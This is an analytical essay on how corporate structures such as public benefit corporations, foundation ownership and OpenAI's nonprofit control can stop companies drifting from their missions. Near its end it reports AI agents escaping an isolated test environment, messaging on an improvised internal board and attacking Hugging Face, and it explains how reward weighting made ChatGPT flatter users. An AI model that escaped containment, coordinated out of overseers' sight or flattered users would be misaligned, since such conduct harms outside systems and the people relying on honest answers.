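If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors could have openly rejected Musk's offer even if they thought the price was excellent. They could have taken a lower offer from a buyer with better plans, or accepted less money in return for severance pay and commitments on content rules. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that PBC directors selling control of a company don't have to make the highest price their only goal, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026).

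MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was running short of cash in January 2025. Two of its lenders, who already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered new financing on condition that they could convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would give the lenders about 85 percent of the company. Shareholders with more than half of the stock demanded a vote, and the chief executive and the company's lawyers recommended one, but a committee of directors approved the deal without one.

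Some of the shareholders sued, and the judge dismissed the case. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent and that they couldn't show gross negligence, and they had offered no specific evidence that it failed to weigh the company's mission. The committee never had to prove that the deal was good for students. The law therefore protects a board that sells the company much as it protects one that refuses to sell. PBC status would have helped Twitter's directors defend the company's values only if they had already wanted to.

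Shareholders can also turn a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) into an ordinary company more easily than before, because the state stopped requiring a supermajority vote in 2020.

### Etsy, Google and the listed PBCs

Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, went public in April 2015 as one of the first certified B Corps to do so. The certification means that an outside body has vouched for a company's social responsibility, whereas a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a legal form. Etsy's chief executive, Chad Dickerson, said the company didn't have to choose between people and profit.

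On May 2, 2017, a hedge fund that owned only 2 percent of Etsy's shares, according to Retail Dive, called on the company to consider selling itself. Etsy announced a quarterly loss and the departure of Dickerson, its chief executive, the same day, according to Fortune's *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017). The board is unlikely to have decided to replace him that quickly, so the fund's public letters probably weren't the whole cause. Two larger investors joined the campaign that month, and Etsy cut 230 jobs during the year, or 22 percent of its staff, according to Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018).

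In November Etsy gave up its B Corp certificate. Keeping it would have meant becoming a benefit corporation, which the new chief executive called a complicated and untested process for a listed company, as EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* reported. His concern was reasonable, because Delaware then required a supermajority vote for such a conversion and gave shareholders a special right to have their shares appraised. The state dropped both rules in 2020, and the software company Veeva, which had listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013, converted the following year.

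Etsy's case counts as a revision, because the company dropped the commitment before doing what keeping it would have required. But investors had ordinary complaints too. Quartz's *Etsy made mistakes from which other B Corps can learn* reports that Etsy spent $40 million on a new office before it was reliably profitable, and that its rules on handmade goods were in tension with its growth before it went public. Profit-minded investors may find it easier to push for changes at a badly run company.

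Google's founders kept voting control through a special class of shares, so unlike Etsy, Google could not be threatened by a hedge fund with 2 percent of its stock. Ortutay notes that critics still accuse it of abandoning "Don't Be Evil." If they are right, founder control was not enough to keep Google to its motto, because founders can change their minds. The motto is too vague to settle the argument, since it names no product or customer that Google would have to refuse.

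Listed PBCs have a short record. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to. They include Veeva, the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker, all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Their survival shows that investors will buy shares in a PBC, but not that the form would protect a mission against a high takeover offer. Before the MPower case, courts had said almost nothing about what PBC directors would owe shareholders in a sale, and the question is still nearly untested.

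### Companies that foundations own

The best evidence that companies don't inevitably drift from their missions comes from those whose controlling shareholder is a charitable foundation. Hart and Zingales give the example of the brewer Carlsberg. In this arrangement, the founder gives the foundation a large block of shares and picks its first board, which then chooses its own successors. A bidder can't take over the company by winning over small shareholders one by one if the foundation holds a majority and refuses to sell.

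Companies controlled by foundations have been rare in the United States since the 1970s but are more common in Europe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews the research and reports that they are relatively successful at making a profit and seem better at resisting short-term pressure. So a company can shut out hostile buyers for a long time without going broke. It appears to help if the foundation's directors keep enough distance from the company's managers to avoid absorbing their priorities, but still think of themselves as the company's owners. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to come to feel like owners because they serve one-year terms.

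The comparison may overstate the benefit of foundation ownership, because founders don't choose at random which companies to give away. Suppose that half of 1,000 companies are strong, with an 80 percent chance of surviving for 40 years, and half are weak, with a 20 percent chance. If founders give 100 of the strong ones to foundations, about 80 percent of those will survive, compared with about 47 percent of the other 900, even if foundation ownership makes no difference. A fairer test would compare each company given to a foundation with one that was equally old, large and profitable at the time but wasn't given to a foundation.

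A company can also survive for a long time and earn steady profits without staying loyal to its purpose. A foundation that pays for its charitable work out of the company's dividends has a reason to want high profits. A board that nobody can remove may protect the company's principles, but it may also protect poor managers. Hart and Zingales think this drawback is tolerable in a charity, where most decisions are about whom to help, but often too serious in a business that has to be efficient.

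### How far the record applies to AI

Frontier developers are in some ways safer from takeover than Twitter was. Musk's offer valued Twitter at about $41.5 billion, and Anthropic was worth roughly 40 times as much at the end of its first day of trading. Few buyers could afford Anthropic, and none could outvote its founders while they hold a majority of shareholder votes.

But an AI developer needs far more capital than Etsy or Twitter did, and the superstakeholders described in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, including employees, can apply pressure without buying the company. OpenAI's employees sold shares in early 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. In other industries, the pursuit of profit often hurts employees through lower wages or layoffs. AI researchers have little reason to fear either, so they share the shareholders'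 appetite for risk.

The chapter considers some ways to change these incentives. A company could give employees extra shares after three years if it had avoided accidents, but the worst harms might take decades to appear, and the board judging the results might itself have drifted from the company's mission. The company could also take out loans that are forgiven if it meets its social goals, or that convert into shares if it abandons them, diluting existing shareholders' stakes, but few investors will lend on such terms.

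Spreading shares more widely could, in principle, make a company more careful. Hart and Zingales give an example in which dropping antibiotics from chicken farming would cost a retailer $120 and save the public $180. If three people own the company equally, each loses $40 and will agree only if they give other people's welfare at least 40 percent as much weight as their own. With 100 equal owners, each loses $1.20, and a weight of about 2 percent is enough. Founders and early employees with large stakes are like the three owners, while the public who bought Anthropic's shares in November are more like the hundred. But dispersed ownership helps only if someone asks the small shareholders, and the founders' majority can still outvote them.

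The victims are also different. Etsy's sellers could take their goods elsewhere, and Twitter's users could close their accounts. The chemical company DuPont, which Hart discussed with ProMarket, is a closer parallel to the harms that people fear from AI. In 1984 it declined to spend about $19 million on burning a toxic chemical and instead polluted the Ohio River, causing illness and death that cost society about $350 million. The people downstream had no contract with DuPont that they could cancel. But an AI catastrophe might also hurt the AI company's shareholders, which gives them a selfish reason for care that DuPont's shareholders mostly lacked.

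The comparison is less favourable to AI companies because they change their products faster. Etsy gave up its B Corp certification about two and a half years after going public, and a frontier AI developer goes through several generations of models in that time. A board that takes a year to notice that the company has changed may be too late to stop a release it should have blocked.

In another example from Hart and Zingales, tough competition lowers the profit from polluting, so a company gives up less by refusing to do it. Suppose a company can make ten units for $5 each by polluting or $8 each cleanly. At a market price of $10, staying clean costs it $30 in profit. At $6, refusing to pollute costs it only $10, but it can't cover the cost of clean production and has to close. If its only rival pollutes, that rival takes over the whole market, and closing may do no good. Hart and Zingales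 leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. Anthropic's founders had to answer that question when they joined the AI race.

### Treating AI developers as ordinary corporations

Some people who worry about AI safety conclude that the public should treat frontier developers as ordinary profit-seeking corporations. They argue that investors and computing suppliers will back only companies that pursue profit, so a frontier developer has to behave like any other business, whatever its founders believe. In their view, special boards and safety policies last only while they cost the company little. They think trusting these safeguards does harm, because lawmakers may let the company regulate itself and mistake its lobbying for neutral advice.

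Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that outsiders' real protection comes from laws that constrain companies or change their incentives. Much of the record supports this as advice to lawmakers. Directors who were legally free to protect outsiders seldom did so when a buyer offered enough money, and a law that relied on unusually principled directors would have failed at Twitter.

However, the argument goes too far as a description of how companies behave. Hart and Zingales cite a 2021 study which found that privately held companies curb pollution more than listed ones, so who owns a company can affect what it does to outsiders. That finding is a warning for Anthropic, which has just listed, but it also shows that companies differ. Regulators can't foresee every decision, and someone inside the company has to make the ones they miss. The cynical view could also be self-fulfilling. If amoral drift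 continues partly because directors wrongly think they must maximize profit, telling them that their company is no different from any other gives them another reason to stop resisting it.

Lawmakers can write rules that would restrain even a company with no conscience, while leaving room for companies that want to do better. But even a modest difference in what two companies will give up for safety could matter to a researcher choosing between them as employers.

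## OpenAI's nonprofit control from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI tried to guard against amoral drift by putting a charity in charge, much as a foundation controls Carlsberg. Its founders announced the nonprofit in December 2015 and promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free from any need to earn a financial return. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) later explained that the founders thought a public charity could do this most effectively. The mission is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its contract with Microsoft came to depend on that definition.

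### The Charter and the cap on profits

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with principles on sharing the benefits of AI, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. Its most unusual promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that this might typically happen once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

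In the terms of the 2013 race model, a company that kept this promise would have no enmity towards careful rivals, and so no reason to cut its precautions to beat them. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since its legal purpose is responsible AI development and Karpf thinks it is winning the race. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI safety advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, found that the promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but that the company had given little public indication of how it viewed the promise.

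The promise is untested, and keeping it could ruin OpenAI. In October 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, put the company's total financial obligations at $1.4 trillion over the next few years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI would struggle to meet those obligations if it stopped competing.

OpenAI first needed investors because AI development cost more than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

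Suppose an investor put in $10 million with returns capped at 100 times that amount. If the investor's share of the profits came to $50 million, the cap would make no difference. If it came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

The cap could also make investors less willing to take risks. Suppose the same investor chooses between a cautious plan that would certainly return $500 million and a reckless one with an even chance of returning $3 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $1.5 billion on average, three times as much as the cautious one. With the cap, it is worth only $500 million, so the investor has no reason to prefer it. But if the cautious plan returned $100 million, the reckless one would still be worth five times as much. The cap therefore discouraged reckless risk-taking only if careful development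 would already make investors extremely rich.

The nonprofit had other protections. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts, the new company's partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors on its website to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. OpenAI had revised its founding promise by taking investors' money, but the charity's directors still legally controlled the whole business.

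### How the board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

The nonprofit had six directors in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The others were the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. A majority of the board could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. Because the directors owed their duties to the charitable purpose, they didn't have to show that a dismissal would be good for investors.

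On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no examples. They appointed the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI that January, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

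On Saturday, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees that Altman had been fired over a breakdown in communication, not financial misconduct or safety. Reuters reported that the directors had also approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies, and that he declined. OpenAI's Charter had contemplated a similar step, committing the company to stop competing with and start assisting a value-aligned, safety-conscious project if that project came close to building AGI first.

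Altman returned to the office for talks on Sunday, November 19, but the two sides could not agree. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

OpenAI's employees responded on Monday with an open letter threatening to follow Altman unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

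Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

The directors lost because OpenAI's employees could leave and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them. No court had found that the directors exceeded their powers, but if they had held out, the nonprofit might have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff.

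Many employees also had a lot of money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors began pulling out of such deals after the dismissal and considered writing OpenAI's equity down to zero. After Altman returned, the sale closed in February 2024. At the prices in the previous section, a stake worth $1 million a year earlier was worth about $2.8 million.

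Employees may have had reasons other than money for signing the letter. They complained that the directors had made accusations without ever giving them written evidence, so even someone who cared only about the mission had reason to doubt the board. Signing also became less risky as more people signed, and an employee who expected most colleagues to leave had little to gain from staying. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of the staff's bargaining power than of their individual beliefs.

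The structure may have contributed to the board's mistake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* speculates that the directors failed to anticipate how employees and Microsoft would react because they had no shareholders to answer to and little contact with daily work. The board might have won if it had prepared its case, warned Microsoft and chosen a successor the staff respected, but only by persuading people it had the legal right to overrule.

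### What Altman's critics and defenders say

Toner said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied. According to her, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, didn't know that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and several times received inaccurate information from him about safety processes. She also said that he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked, which compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution.

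Toner said employees signed the staff letter because they had heard that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, and because many were afraid to oppose him. In an article for *The Economist* that month, she and McCauley concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

Altman's defenders rely largely on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the old board had lost trust in Altman, but not over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The reviewers found that his conduct did not require his removal. They accepted that the directors had acted in good faith, but criticised them for removing him quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance to respond.

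Taylor and Summers also rejected Toner's account. They pointed out that ChatGPT's launch seemed less momentous at the time because the model behind it had already been available for months. Taylor noted that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return.

Both accounts could be largely true. A chief executive can mislead a board even if none of the company's products is unsafe, and directors can't oversee safety if they don't trust what he tells them. Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. Toner was defending a decision that had led to her leaving the board, and Taylor and Summers had joined it under the settlement that brought Altman back. OpenAI has published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

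The episode is therefore weak evidence that Altman put profit ahead of safety, but much stronger evidence that the board could not enforce a decision it was entitled to make. By the standard in the first section, Microsoft and the employees overrode the safeguard.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that donations and investments with capped returns could not pay for AGI. In a letter to California's attorney general the following May, it also cited "intense competition from for-profit companies". Investors added to the pressure, as SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could sharply cut its planned investment if OpenAI had not restructured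 by the end of 2025.

A group of former employees asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the new company would have the same legal form as Anthropic and Musk's xAI, "except that they do not support a nonprofit". The comparison was fair on that point, but the spokesperson did not address the main complaint, that the nonprofit would lose control of the company.

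In February 2025, Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its mission, led a $97 billion bid for control of the company, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's own plan was reportedly going to give the nonprofit a stake worth about $30 billion, less than a third of Musk's offer. Musk's lawyer later wrote that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if the nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

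The bid also gave OpenAI's managers a self-interested reason to keep the nonprofit strong. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Letting a charity alone appoint the directors protects the company's managers as well as its mission, because a buyer then can't win control by offering shareholders a high price, as Musk did at Twitter.

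In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It did so after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and its review took more than a year. Tallarita's doubt that attorneys general have time to police nonprofits closely may still be justified for charities that attract less attention.

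### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake in the new public benefit corporation. That stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent, worth $135 billion.

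The caps on investors' profits disappeared, so the investor in the earlier example whose share came to $3 billion would now keep all of it. In exchange, the foundation got a much larger stake and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or what all the old caps were, so outsiders can't tell whether the foundation got a fair price. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer fast growth even when caution would be better for the public.

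The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. Fortune reported that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models, and that an independent panel will verify any claim that OpenAI has built AGI. Under the old terms, the nonprofit's board could have declared AGI and ended Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI could have chosen not to sell the technology at all. Given what happened in 2023, the board might not have been able to use that power if Microsoft resisted, but OpenAI gave it up before anyone had tested it.

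The following comparison draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
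| Charter's promise to assist a rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, reportedly | 26 percent ($130 billion), plus a warrant |

The nonprofit is far better off than it would have been under the December 2024 plan, but it has less power than it had when the board dismissed Altman. By the standard in the first section, OpenAI revised its safeguard, and the attorneys general limited the revision.

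### What the foundation can still do

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the foundation's board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. It has these rights through a special class of shares, which only it can decide to give up. Any change to the PBC's mission and any sale of the PBC's main assets also need the board's approval.

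Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to ownership, removing a director against the foundation's wishes would require the support of about 90 percent of the shares outside the foundation (66.7 / 74). Microsoft would have to agree, because the remaining shareholders together own only 47 percent. The foundation would still choose the replacement.

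The PBC's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests on most questions, as in any Delaware public benefit corporation, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. If OpenAI's safety team asked for another month of testing, as in Sharma's example, the directors could not lawfully refuse on the grounds that the company would miss its quarterly target.

They might still find other grounds to refuse. A director could argue in good faith that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, and that this would be bad for humanity. The rule formally excludes commercial pressure, but directors can still present competitive pressure as a concern about the mission. They could also see profit as serving the mission. Taylor said when the deal closed that the more OpenAI succeeded as a company, the more the nonprofit's stake would be worth, and that the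 nonprofit would spend that money on charity. A director who accepts this could regard almost any profitable decision as good for the mission.

The rule's reach also depends on what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a dangerous model clearly counts. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can also conflict with its mission. People could also disagree about whether the rule covers how much computing power OpenAI gives its safety researchers.

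The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, so outsiders don't know the exact limits of that authority.

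The attorneys general also gained some continuing influence. They get 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of other PBCs. California's memorandum ends only if both the state and OpenAI agree in writing, so it is harder to revise than a safety policy the company wrote for itself.

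### The deadline for separate directors

When the deal closed, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Directors with both seats have to switch between two duties, and they help run the company that the foundation is supposed to supervise. OpenAI therefore promised that, within a year, a second foundation director would have no seat on the PBC's board.

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY as directors. But Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that they each joined both boards, so neither counted towards the promise. On September 9 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback. He sits only on the foundation's board and serves on its safety committee.

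OpenAI thus met the deadline with seven weeks to spare. California's memorandum, however, calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, an existing director would have had to leave the PBC's board, and Christiano would not count. Delaware's version requires at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the PBC's board, and OpenAI clearly satisfied that. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment of the company's first year under the agreement, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

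The same assessment objects that only two of the foundation's 11 directors now sit outside the PBC's board. The other nine could outvote them on whether to remove a PBC director. The two can do more on the safety committee, which has its own powers and can draw on Christiano's expertise.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI could have chosen someone far less likely to challenge it. But appointing a director constrains a company little until that director opposes something, and Christiano himself wants the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

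### Whether the control is illusory

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that when the deal closed, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain argues that the restructuring contradicts OpenAI's charitable mission, but calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. These judgments are compatible, because Weissman was describing how the nonprofit had behaved and Not For Private Gain was mostly comparing its legal powers with those in the original plan.

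Some evidence has since appeared against Weissman's view that Kolter's committee is illusory. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay a model on two occasions, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

But Kolter did not say in his testimony which models were delayed, for how long, or how the delays affected OpenAI, and without those details we can't conclude that the safeguard worked. A delay of a few days might do OpenAI almost no harm, whereas two months could let a rival launch first. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it for a major sacrifice.

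In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped their isolated environment during pre-release testing and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's 2026 review identifies several chances to prevent the attack. Agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised internal board since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed a server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

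Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about these warnings. If it didn't, its right to information was of little use, and if it did but let the tests continue, the directors made a serious misjudgment. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of development as well as release, but the committee's most clearly stated power is to halt a release, and these models caused damage before OpenAI had released them.

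Other AI companies' models, including Anthropic's, have also broken into outside systems during tests, so the incident doesn't prove that nonprofit control made OpenAI unusually careless. It does suggest that part-time directors need help with oversight. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although the foundation had hired people to give away money. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description fits the plan OpenAI abandoned in 2025 better than the agreement that replaced it.

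The directors' outside interests are another concern. The PBC's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board decides who is independent. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* also points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo had personal stakes in Cerebras. Such deals may be good for OpenAI, but a director with money in a supplier has a personal reason to favour growth, unrelated to the mission.

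The evidence so far supports a view between the two judgments. The foundation has used its powers at least twice, though what it gave up to do so is unknown, and there is no public evidence that it used them when OpenAI's tests were going wrong. Its powers would be hardest to use in another attempt to dismiss the chief executive, because employees can still leave together after the recapitalisation, and the directors could face the same threat as in 2023.

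### Musk v. OpenAI and the postponed listing

Musk also sued to enforce the founding promise. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial. California declined to join the suit. After the attorneys general made their deal with OpenAI, Musk's lead lawyer said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

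Musk had helped fund the nonprofit, but he also owned a competitor. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused him, weeks before the trial, of repeatedly trying to seize control of the nonprofit for personal gain. Musk could have a selfish motive and still be right that OpenAI broke a promise, but his $97 billion bid makes it difficult to treat him as a neutral guardian of the charity.

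The trial took place in the spring of 2026 and did not undo the restructuring. In September the foundation still held its special shares, and OpenAI had not amended the PBC's charter. But the case forced people to testify, and the litigation brought out Kolter's account of the two delays, Taylor's description of the nonprofit and details of Altman's investments. By then OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission, so the public had learned more about the safety committee from a competitor's lawsuit than from the disclosures the attorneys general negotiated.

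OpenAI drafted a filing in June 2026 for a stock market listing, then postponed the listing, possibly to 2027. On the day the recapitalisation closed, Altman had called a listing "the most likely path" because the company would need so much capital. Companies postpone listings for many reasons, so the delay is weak evidence about OpenAI's commitment to its mission.

A listing would not automatically end the foundation's control. If OpenAI issued 10 percent more shares, the foundation's stake would fall from 26 to about 23.6 percent. Removing a director against the foundation's wishes would then take about 87 percent of the other shares, instead of 90. The greater danger is that OpenAI might ask the foundation to give up some of its rights to make the shares more attractive. Nine of the 11 people deciding would also be directors of the company raising the money. The attorneys general would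 get notice of any material reduction in those rights. A coalition of California charities and labour groups has asked Bonta to examine the foundation's independence before any listing, according to the Economic Security Project.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state has yet to prove these allegations.

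The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than relying on the memorandum. Bonta could have used both laws against a company that had never promised to put its mission first. Under them, he does not have to show what the directors considered when they made a particular decision. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, he would probably need records of the board's reasoning, and he already accuses OpenAI of withholding information about the incidents.

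The state is now suing both the foundation and the PBC it was supposed to supervise. The memorandum had presented the foundation as the public's guardian inside OpenAI.

Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, each could owe up to $2.5 billion. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to stop the practices behind them. An order to stop those practices could restrict how OpenAI tests its models before release, and OpenAI would have to obey it even if the foundation's directors never used their power to intervene.

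## OpenAI's product decisions under pressure to grow

OpenAI's directors can halt a release, but managers and engineers normally set ChatGPT's tone and decide which research team gets more chips. They often make these decisions under a deadline and based on a few numbers. In April 2025, one such decision made ChatGPT flatter its users, when 500 million people were using it every week.

### How an update made ChatGPT flatter people

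The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. Engineers first show the model examples of good answers. Then they have it answer many prompts, score each answer, and adjust the model to give high-scoring answers more often. The score combines several "reward signals", including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

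For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good by itself. But OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the user ratings count for 30 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery.

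### Why OpenAI released it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Engineers had built many versions of the update and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred a version called HH, and four employees said that people who tried it were also more likely to come back every day.

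Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that when OpenAI started tracking use in early 2023, colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. But the team had no score to weigh against the A/B test. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its release process didn't test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious use.

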